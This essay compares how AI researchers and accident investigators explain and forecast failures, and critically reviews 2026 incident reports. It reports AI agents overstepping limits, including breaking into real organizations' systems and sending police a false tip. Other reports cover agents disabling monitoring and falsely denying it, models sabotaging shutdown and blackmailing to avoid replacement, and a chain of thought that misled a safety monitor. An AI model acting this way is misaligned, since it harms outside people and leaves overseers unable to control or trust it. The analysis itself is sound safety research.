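About half of the method's skill comes from knowing how often each kind of bad behavior has appeared in the past, which requires no explanation. But a developer can't use these past rates to tell which of two datasets is more dangerous. When Chen and colleagues compared cases involving the same behavior, the past rate alone had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance. Adding the model's own rate of bad answers before training raised the AUROC to 0.70, and reading the data as well raised it to about 0.79.

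The persona explanation, which people had devised after the fact, contributed to the part of the method that analyzes the data. If bad data gives a model a generally bad character, then the data's strongest push toward any one kind of misbehavior should help predict the other kinds. Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each dataset encouraged each of the 16 behaviors and took the highest score, so the explanation could now be used to make forecasts that might prove wrong. The highest score had by far the largest weight in the formula and a correlation of 0.79 with how many kinds of misbehavior a dataset caused.

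However, the weight overstates how much the persona idea added. When the researchers removed the persona score and kept the dataset's score for the behavior being predicted, the forecasts were just as good. The two scores were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97), so either could replace the other. Removing both lowered AUROC from about 0.80 to 0.74. The experiment therefore shows that reading the data helps, but it can't distinguish the persona explanation from the simpler idea that data which looks bad tends to make models worse.

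The method is also better at assessing datasets than at predicting what a particular model will learn from them, because only one of its four signals depends on the model, and the method does almost as well without that signal. The tests fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples at a time and measured behavior with multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not match what models do in open conversation.

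Chen and colleagues tested whether the forecasts could help them choose suspicious examples to remove from an ordinary training set. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models they tested were less misaligned when trained on the filtered data than on the original. But for GPT-4.1, removing the same number of examples at random worked better. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the filtered data had no clear advantage over the original.

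A more basic limit is that someone has to name the bad behavior before the method can forecast it. In early 2025, a forecaster who asked only whether training GPT-4o on insecure code would make it write more insecure code would have correctly said yes but missed the broader misalignment that the training also caused. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, but they have not tested this on behaviors that weren't used to develop the method.

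### Behavior too rare to see in testing

Some failures are hard to forecast because they are rare, even when everyone knows what to look for. Suppose one request in 100,000 leads a model to give dangerous help. A test of 1,000 requests has only about a 1 percent chance of including one, but a product that receives 10 million requests a day will get about 100 such requests daily.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to forecast rare unwanted behavior. For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest rose predictably as they sampled more requests. By extending that trend, they could forecast the worst cases among up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

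This method can predict a model's misbehavior without explaining why it happens. It assumes that real requests will resemble the test requests, and the trend might not hold for a new kind of user or a later version of the model.

### Experts in other fields

If AI researchers explain better than they predict, they resemble experts in other fields. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and found that simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue, often did at least as well as the experts. Those who interpreted events through one big idea forecast less accurately than those who drew on many. A big idea makes any outcome easy to explain, which may be why experts who rely on one are slow to notice that their forecasts are poor.

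Behavioral scientists resemble AI researchers more closely, because they forecast experiments. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the predictions of 640 behavioral scientists with those of simple rules in five studies. In one, 90 practitioners predicted how much 53 nudges would increase gym visits. On average, they expected 2.5 extra visits a week. The real increase was about one visit every six weeks, so their average prediction was about 15 times too high and far less accurate than assuming the nudges would have no effect.

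In another study, 76 psychologists estimated the chance that published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50 percent every time. They expected 54 percent of the findings to hold up, and about 32 percent did. If they had known that overall rate, they would have scored better by giving it as their answer for every finding.

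These were hard tests because scientists tend to run experiments whose results are not obvious. A rule that predicts no effect will also seem accurate in a field where most effects turn out to be small. That rule would have failed badly on emergent misalignment, where the researchers in Evans's survey apparently underestimated the effect. Overseers therefore can't correct expert forecasts just by assuming that every effect will be smaller than the experts predict.

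Experience may make forecasts slightly more accurate. In a study of 126 trials by American government "nudge units", scientists who had run more than five such trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points, about 1.4 points less than those who had run none, though this difference was not statistically significant. The true average effect was 1.6 points, so even the most experienced group expected the nudges to work more than twice as well as they did.

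## What goes wrong when accidents are investigated afterwards?

Engineers and doctors have explained failures after the fact for far longer than AI researchers have, and their critics have studied how they do it. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a useful case because investigators could compare it with more than a hundred earlier missions. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

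### Where the story starts and stops

An investigator could explain the Columbia accident by saying that foam damaged the shuttle's wing. That doesn't explain why the foam came off, or why NASA was flying a shuttle that shed foam when its own design rules forbade it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the accident back to managers who treated foam as a maintenance problem, pressure to finish part of the International Space Station on time, and shrinking budgets after the Cold War. An investigator could name the foam damage or any of these factors as the cause, and each suggests a different fix, from a tougher wing to a looser schedule.

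The facts of an accident don't determine where investigators should stop asking why. Rasmussen points out in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that anyone looking for the causes of an accident afterwards needs a pragmatic stopping rule. In related work, Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they run out of information, reach a familiar kind of fault, or find something they know how to fix. These are sensible ways to limit the work, but if pilot error is familiar and airlines know how to retrain pilots, many investigations will end at pilot error, whether or not retraining would prevent the next crash.

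What investigators look for also affects what they find. In 2009, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared eight investigation manuals and found that all of them were based on much the same model of accidents, in which human, technical and organizational problems combine in a complex but linear chain. They argued that investigators find the kinds of causes their model includes, and then fix those. They compared manuals rather than finished investigations, so they couldn't show how often this leads to a wrong answer.

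Dekker (2002) argues in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* that investigators can also assemble a cause from scattered evidence. In 1995, an airliner that had left almost two hours late hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The official investigators thought the crew had been hurrying. They cited the captain's request to keep the speed up during the descent and, ten minutes later, a four-second exchange in which the pilots accepted a straight-in approach. Dekker objects that the investigators picked such remarks from more than half an hour of flying, where each had its own context. Once they had settled on haste, they could always find more signs of it.

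That weakens the evidence for haste, but the explanation could still be true. Recordings from other late flights that landed safely would help test it. If their crews talked the same way, we can learn little from the remarks about why this plane crashed.

Dekker criticizes two other habits. Investigators list things the crew could have done to avoid the crash, which doesn't explain what the crew did. They also point to information the crew missed. After the Cali crash, the manufacturer listed several displays that would have shown the plane was turning left. But people who are busy with something else can miss information in front of them, and investigators know which display the crew should have been watching only because they have hindsight.

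### What the outcome hides

David Woods and Richard Cook argue in *Perspectives on Human Error* that reviewers who know the outcome oversimplify the situation people faced. They assume that anyone who knew a relevant fact would have thought of it in time, that anyone who had the data would have seen what it meant, and that everyone could tell which goal mattered most. Like the students in Fischhoff's experiments, they find the important facts obvious because they already know what happened.

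One of Woods and Cook's examples is a crash at Dryden, Ontario, where a pilot made what at first looked like a reckless decision to take off with ice on the wings. The pilot had wanted to leave some passengers behind and carry enough fuel for a direct flight, but the airline had insisted on a refueling stop at Dryden. Freezing rain began after the plane landed. The crew had to keep the engines running because the plane's auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport had no equipment to restart them. Safety rules forbade deicing with an engine on. Staying at Dryden would have stranded a full plane of passengers and might have brought the pilot a penalty.

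The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the pilot was reckless, replacing reckless pilots should prevent similar crashes, but if the airline had left the pilot without a good option, a careful replacement would face the same dilemma at the next poorly equipped airport. The official inquiry reached the second explanation by reconstructing what the pilot knew at each stage. This shows that investigators can overcome hindsight, though in this case it took them four volumes.

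### The same care, a different outcome

Experts judge identical work more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only the outcome, from temporary injury to permanent or the reverse. They randomly divided the cases into two sets. The reviewers, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

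The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they did the reverse. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Some reviewers may have switched to "impossible to judge", so outright criticism may have changed by less than these amounts.

A shift of about 30 points seems too large for the severity of the injury to justify. Poor care presumably causes worse injuries on average, so a reviewer who knows little else about a case can reasonably treat a severe injury as some evidence of poor care, but these reviewers had a description of the care itself.

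Doctors who supervise trainees show a smaller effect. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a 2023 experiment in which 62 supervisors scored trainees' decisions in six cases with ambiguous diagnoses. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the last sentence of the case reported a good outcome and 5.25 when it reported a bad one. A score of 5 or below meant that the trainee's performance was insufficient.

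Training in investigation may reduce this outcome bias but doesn't seem to remove it. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people accounts of three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. The events and findings stayed the same, but the outcome for the patient varied between little or no harm, severe harm and death. The participants included 41 experts in patient safety, 30 of whom had clinical backgrounds, had trained in the field and had done at least ten investigations.

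Across all participants, the average rating of the staff's responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Among the experts, 6 of 41 chose at least one punitive recommendation when there was little or no harm, 5 when the harm was severe and 10 when the patient died. That pattern fits outcome bias, but a difference of four or five people could easily be chance, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

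The outcome most clearly affected which incidents people wanted to investigate. The average rating for the importance of investigating rose from 4.09 out of 5 to 4.73 when the patient died, although Lea and colleagues had designed the incidents so that people could learn equally much from each. An organization that investigates mainly the worst outcomes will collect many explanations of disasters but few records of the same mistakes ending harmlessly, so it can't tell how often those mistakes lead to disaster.

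### Columbia's warning signs

Columbia shows why those records matter. Foam had come off the tank on 65 of the 79 shuttle missions with available images. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their protective tiles, most of them probably from foam. The foam that hit Columbia's wing came from the left bipod ramp, a thick piece of foam, shaped by hand, that covered part of the attachment between the shuttle and the tank. Foam loss from this ramp on six earlier missions was a more specific sign of the danger, but all six landed safely.

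| Launch | Foam missing from the left ramp | NASA's response at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles and closed the matter |
| January 1990 | Part of a larger hole, up to 28 inches across | Blamed trapped gas and made vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | One office accepted the risk, and another saw no safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
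| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Ordered a study of the cause and kept flying |

Foam loss in general was almost useless as a warning. It occurred on about 82 percent of missions, so observing it could multiply the odds of a disaster by only about 1/0.82, or 1.2. Losing foam from the left ramp was more informative. Among the 72 missions with good enough images, it happened on the accident flight and on 6 of the other 71, so by the same calculation it multiplied the odds by

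1 / (6/71) ≈ 11.8.

A figure based on one accident is very rough, but the contrast is large. Someone who read only the file on the last flight would see two warning signs but couldn't tell which deserved more attention.

NASA's managers made the opposite mistake and took the safe landings as evidence that foam was harmless. Suppose that losing ramp foam had a 1 in 7 chance of destroying a shuttle. The probability of six safe missions in a row would still be

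(6/7)⁶ ≈ 0.40.

The managers had even less evidence than this, because they knew of only four of the six. The record was too short to justify their confidence or to show that the next loss of ramp foam was likely to be fatal.

Explanations contributed to that confidence. As shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to classify foam strikes as "in-family", its term for a problem it had seen before and believed it understood. After the 1990 loss, engineers blamed gas trapped under the foam and made holes to let it out. When an even larger piece of the ramp came off in 1992, NASA could have questioned this explanation, but it again blamed poor venting. Experiments for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later indicated that other mechanisms may have been involved.

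Foam had even come up in the investigation of the 1986 Challenger disaster, when Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, cited the program's handling of a contractor's worries about foam damage as an example of how well it managed risk. After Challenger, engineers redesigned the rocket joint that had failed, and no shuttle was lost that way again, but changing how managers interpreted warnings was much harder. The Columbia board found many of the same organizational failings 17 years later, including concerns that people had not voiced and trends that nobody had analyzed, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

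The board itself nearly accepted a false pattern. Five of the seven ramp losses happened on Columbia, and board members at first thought NASA should have noticed. But in the early years only Columbia and Challenger carried cameras that photographed the tank after it separated. The board had images of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions and only 14 of Discovery's 30, and it concluded that the pattern probably came from having more pictures of Columbia. That is plausible, because before the accident Columbia had flown about 35 percent of the missions with usable images and had four of the six losses. Chance alone would give it four or more of the six about one time in ten.

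### Accidents nobody could have listed in advance

People may also dismiss a good explanation because the accident happened to someone else. Cook and Woods studied the response to a chemical fire that safety systems at a large factory had put out automatically. Reviewers concentrated on differences, real and imagined, between the circumstances of the incident and their own. A difference is a good reason not to worry only if it would have prevented the accident. For example, a hospital that hears of a fatal overdose elsewhere has no reason to feel safer because its own nurses are more experienced, unless experienced nurses would have caught the error.

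The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in systems such as nuclear power plants, small failures can interact in ways no designer anticipated and spread before operators understand them. A system with 100 parts that can each fail in one way has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three. Investigators may perfectly explain the combination that occurred and still fail to foresee the next accident, because they know little about the other combinations.

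Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that accidents have no single root cause, and that the same accident is very unlikely to happen again because the mixture of hidden flaws is always changing. Fixes aimed at the last accident usually make the system more complicated, which creates new ways for it to fail. If this is right, investigations may leave people more confident but less safe.

Columbia is only partly an example of this. The full combination of failures happened once, but the loss of ramp foam, which was essential to the accident, happened at least seven times. Investigators who can't foresee how failures will combine may still be able to find one that keeps recurring and eliminate it.

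### Why flying became safer anyway

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that investigating accidents afterwards works. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39. Better engines, radar and flight simulators account for some of the improvement, but accident investigators identified many of the hazards that engineers and regulators then reduced.

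Investigators can recommend useful safety measures without predicting the next accident. After the Cali crash, American investigators recommended that regulators evaluate a device that compares a plane's position with a map of the terrain and warns the crew about high ground ahead. In 2000, regulators issued a rule requiring such devices on airliners. The device can help a crew that is hurried, tired or lost, so its value doesn't depend on whether the investigators were right about the role of haste. Dekker accepts that asking what could have prevented an accident may be a good way to find countermeasures, even though it doesn't explain what people did.

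If a hazard contributes to a share s of accidents, and a fix prevents a fraction f of those, the accident rate falls by sf, as long as the fix creates no new dangers. Nobody has to know which flights it will save. Small improvements also compound. If each fix removed 10 percent of the remaining risk, 35 of them would leave

0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025

of the original risk, making flying about 40 times safer. The numbers are invented, but they show how a long series of modest fixes could produce a gain as large as aviation's. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, similarly argues that even if complex systems inevitably produce incidents, organizations can reduce the risk of disaster by reporting and learning from the small ones.

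Aviation investigators have advantages that the shuttle program lacked. Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders of flight data and cockpit sound, so investigators rely less on memory and guesswork. NASA had no adequate images of the left ramp for 41 of its 113 shuttle missions. Many countries also have investigation agencies that are independent of the airlines, manufacturers and regulators whose mistakes they may have to report. The shuttle managers who decided how seriously to treat the October 2002 foam loss were also responsible for keeping missions on schedule.

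Airlines also operate millions of flights a year with a limited number of aircraft types. Investigators can check whether a suspicious sign is common on normal flights, and regulators can see whether accidents become rarer after a fix. The shuttle, by contrast, flew 113 times in 22 years. Sharing lessons across companies also helps. ISHN's *Staying safe* credits such collaboration with major safety gains in the airline and nuclear industries.

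Finally, someone has to make sure that the fixes happen. The US National Transportation Safety Board tracks the responses to its recommendations, and regulators can require repairs. NASA closed its review of the 1983 foam loss after repairing the tiles, and there is no record that it corrected what made the foam come off. After the October 2002 foam loss, it let the deadline for explaining the cause slip until after Columbia's planned return. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz considered this kind of failure typical. He thought that organizations forget what they have learned, and *Learning lessons from chemical incidents* quotes his argument that industrial accidents are not caused by a lack of knowledge about how to prevent them.

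*Accident investigation* describes industries that investigate accidents but whose safety figures have barely changed for several years. It notes that some specialists would rather study how people keep routine operations safe. Such studies could also provide the comparisons that investigators lack when they look only at failures.

A fix may also depend on an untested prediction. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, investigators found that software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Within two weeks of the crash, American regulators ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling this, and let the plane keep flying. The regulators had identified a real cause, but they were also predicting that pilots in an emergency would carry out the instructions correctly and in time. In March 2019 the same software activated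 on another 737 MAX in Ethiopia. Its pilots followed some of the instructions but could not regain control, and the plane crashed.

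## What do AI companies' incident reports explain, and what do they predict?

AI companies' incident reports also contain predictions, which the companies may publish before anyone has tested them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that in these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

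In September, Anthropic revised its explanation and disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on outside websites. Later that month, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covered two cases OpenAI had disclosed. The table separates each company's account of what happened from its explanation and its predictions.

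| Report | What happened | Why | What to expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 30 | Three Claude models entered real organizations' systems | They took the systems for part of the exercise | Better controls and training can overcome this type of risk |
| Anthropic, September 9 | A fourth model had done so too | Models discounted evidence that the systems were real, or pursued their task recklessly | Such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and current training can probably correct it |
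| Anthropic, October 9 | Models took unintended actions on real websites, such as sending police a false tip | In the police case, the instructions did not rule out submitting forms | Monitoring may miss such actions, so internal tests stay offline for now |
| OpenAI, October 20 | Two agents weakened the company's monitoring | They read routine instructions as permission, perhaps out of "over-persistence" | Unclear until OpenAI has built new tests |

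### The hidden counterfactual

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Even if Claude sincerely believed this, the explanation is reassuring only if Claude would have held back had it known the systems were real.

The July explanation therefore contained a hidden prediction about a situation that had not occurred:

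P(attack | the model thinks the systems are real) is far lower than P(attack | the model thinks they are simulated).

Anthropic had not yet tested this. It had relied on the models' chains of thought, which regularly described the internet as simulated. For the September report, its researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded incidents, changed the evidence in front of them, and measured how often they still acted against outside systems. These are the results for Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package in a public software repository, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target:

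| Model | What the researchers added | Runs with actions against outside systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
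| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but they did not make it less likely to go ahead. It stopped only when someone told it plainly that the target was real, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of runs. So the hidden prediction was right when Mythos 5 was told the truth, but wrong when it had to infer the truth from strong evidence. Overseers should worry more about the second case, because a model working on a real system will seldom be told that the system is real.

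For Opus 4.7, the July explanation was about the wrong belief. The model had recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack, and evidence about permission changed its behavior. An overseer who attributed both incidents to the model's belief that it was in a simulation would have chosen a fix that had no effect on Opus 4.7.

Anthropic withdrew its July account and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". A few weeks earlier, Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, had urged similar caution about system cards. They cite claims that a model viewed a permissions bypass as legitimate and that a model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior. They point out that researchers often read a model's activations after it has acted, and a representation of past deception could be very different from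 an intention to deceive. They still think detecting such a representation can be valuable. They recommend testing causal claims by experiment, as with Gemma's parameter names, although it is often hard to design a change that isolates a single cause.

The September report shows why this caution is sensible. In 44 of the 234 places where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, a natural-language autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real. This may mean that the model had doubts it didn't express. But these autoencoders can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls the evidence weak.

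### What made the models go on or stop

"Mythos 5 discounted evidence that its surroundings were real" is a better explanation than "it believed it was in a simulation", because Anthropic tested when the discounting happens. Researchers showed the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time, to other copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of them likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated the evidence that way after only about 1 percent of its actions. The model could evidently recognize the signs, so something about its situation during the incident must have kept it from doing so.

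Part of the answer seems to be momentum. When the researchers inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone just before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time, compared with only 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier. Overseers can use this to predict that an instruction will lose force as a model carries on with what it was already doing. The result also casts some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion in July that clearer instructions at the start would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but it doesn't refute it, because a model that knew the limits from the beginning might never have built up the momentum.

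Another condition is an impossible task with no way to quit. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, began attacking other systems after its assigned target shut down. When researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four steps of losing the target. The option helped less once the model was debating whether the internet was real. From that point, it quit within ten steps only 40 percent of the time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outside system.

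These experiments are limited because the researchers restarted the models after they had been working for a long time, another Claude model sometimes had to make up the responses of outside systems, and AI graders judged most of the results. But the comparisons are far more informative than asking the models what they believed. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the company's system, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When they then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it always answered that it had none. The follow-up question practically supplied that answer, so neither reply reliably shows what the model had believed.

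Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to such questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet the chain of thought had misled Anthropic in July, and it also misled an AI monitor the company tested, which reads records of a model's work afterward and flags dangerous behavior. The monitor flagged about 50 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the chain of thought, but only about 1 percent when it could, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

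### Is "over-persistence" an explanation?

OpenAI's October cases involved agents doing routine programming. On October 3, an agent doing repair work turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and it thought this also covered the alerts. On October 6, OpenAI discovered that an agent moving a program had removed the program's connection to the monitoring system to make it match a reference version, and had then falsely told the user that it had not. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider these incidents among its most severe.

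According to ABC News, both agents had considered whether they should preserve the monitoring. OpenAI says the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but that it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Over-persistence presumably means continuing a task when the model should have stopped or asked. Unless OpenAI can say when this happens, the term labels the behavior without explaining or predicting it.

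If the agents misread their instructions, a plain order to leave the monitoring on should stop them. If they were too persistent, they might disobey that order when the monitoring got in the way of their work, but leave it alone otherwise. OpenAI could compare these explanations by giving agents the order in some tasks where monitoring is an obstacle and in others where it isn't. Neither explanation accounts well for the false denial, though the agent may have lost track of what it had done. OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

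A similar dispute shows that the choice of explanation matters. Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown even when instructed to allow it, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that much of the behavior came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this case to argue that a claim about what a model does needs different evidence from a claim about why it does it. By that standard, OpenAI handled its October cases well because it was definite about what the agents did and tentative about why. Readers who learn that nobody can yet explain a failure are less likely to be falsely confident than readers of Anthropic's July report.

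Anthropic's October report describes another form of the same problem. In July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing tasks on random web pages when it came to a police page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching the killer's description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

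That explanation implies that a rule against forms would have prevented the tip, which is plausible and easy to test. But it doesn't explain why the model didn't treat a false statement about a murder as destructive. A developer who only adds forms to the list of forbidden actions should expect the next failure to involve another action that isn't on the list.

### How well the forecasts hold up

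In September, Anthropic predicted that the behaviors behind the break-ins would be unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody asks Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Its own tests suggest that these behaviors can occur without an instruction to attack. In a simulation, researchers gave models programming and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or leaving a restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59 percent of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70 percent, compared with 15 percent for the newer Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

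Anthropic says it doesn't know how often real users set impossible tasks, so break-ins could be rare in ordinary use. The October cases, some of which came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude, also included models working around restrictions. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. The prediction may well be right about serious attacks, but that wouldn't mean Claude respects limits whenever nobody has asked it to attack something.

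The July report attributed the break-ins mainly to the setup mistake, which suggests that the behavior should disappear once the setup is right. Fixing the setup can keep a model away from real systems, but it doesn't change what the model does when it reaches them. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as was then its standard practice, provide evidence that the behavior can occur without a setup mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

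Anthropic also made a tentative forecast from a trend. In July, it observed that Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had continued its attack after recognizing a real target, while the newest, the internal research model, had stopped. It called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but said it needed more tests. When it ran them, the research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of restarts from the same point. If each further stretch of ten actions gave the model a fresh 5.5 percent chance of stopping, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

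1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

If the same motive kept it going every time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but the good outcome in July was largely luck.

In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22 percent of runs and the newer Mythos 5 in 82 percent. In Anthropic's earlier tests of destructive behavior in programming tasks, the rate had fallen from 40–48 percent for Opus 4.6 to 18–25 percent for Mythos Preview, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary by hugobowne. The September report also rates biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos Preview averages about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Extrapolating from Mythos Preview would have given the wrong prediction for Mythos 5, so the good scores of Mythos 5.1 are not a strong reason to expect the next model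 to do well.

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behavior, but it identified a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practiced on tasks that were impossible for legitimate reasons and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests. Because the difference was within the normal variation between training runs and employees found this version more usable, Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake.

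In a later experiment, Anthropic gave more of this kind of practice to a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that such training helps, but weaker evidence about the original decision, because the copy practiced on more diverse tasks than Anthropic had when it trained Mythos 5. The tests before release were meant to predict this problem, but they had shown only a small difference.

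### Did corrected failures come back?

The order in which companies disclose incidents can make it look as if their fixes keep failing, even when the dates of the incidents don't support that conclusion. Anthropic, for example, explained the break-ins in July and announced changes at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It then disclosed another break-in in September and the false police tip in October.

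| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 |
| Three other break-ins | April or later | July 24 | July 30 |
| False tip to police | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 |

Anthropic discovered the January break-in last, although it happened first. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the police tip to July 18, twelve days before the first report. These two incidents show that Anthropic took a long time to notice what its models were doing, not that a fix failed. If it had found the January break-in promptly, it could have corrected the setup before the other three. ABC News reports that OpenAI has also discovered several similar incidents since its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but some of them may have happened before the hack.

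A lack of new break-ins wouldn't show that Anthropic's explanation is right, because Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. A model with the same tendencies would therefore do less harm now. A better test is whether newer models behave differently in the old situations. When researchers placed Opus 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it declined to continue every time. But it almost never declined at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking neighboring systems, so the improvement on one incident did not carry over to a closely related one.

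Blackmail is the best-known failure that a company has explained and says it has corrected. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair when given information that it might be replaced. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and other misconduct occurred in as many as 96 percent of the scenarios. Anthropic later traced the behavior to online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company claims to have removed such behavior completely from newer models.

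Good scores on the original tests can't fully support that claim. Anthropic chose not to report Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on these scenarios (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it recognized them as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

In follow-up research, Anthropic reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests but also described other ways models act against their users, such as altering records, hiding a change to code or coaching a person to act for them. These behaviors may not have the same cause as the blackmail, so they don't prove that the correction failed. But an overseer would have been wrong to conclude from the end of blackmail that such misconduct had ended.

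OpenAI's October case also shows how a fix can miss a related failure. The company had already trained its models to remember instructions better, but better memory would not have stopped the agent from turning off the alerts, because the agent had remembered an instruction and applied it too broadly.

### Who can check

Companies have a stake in how they explain their failures, and they choose which records to search, which incidents to call severe and which explanation to publish. In its July report, Anthropic contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's and concluded that its own were mainly operational. This was the more flattering explanation, and Anthropic published it a week after starting its review.

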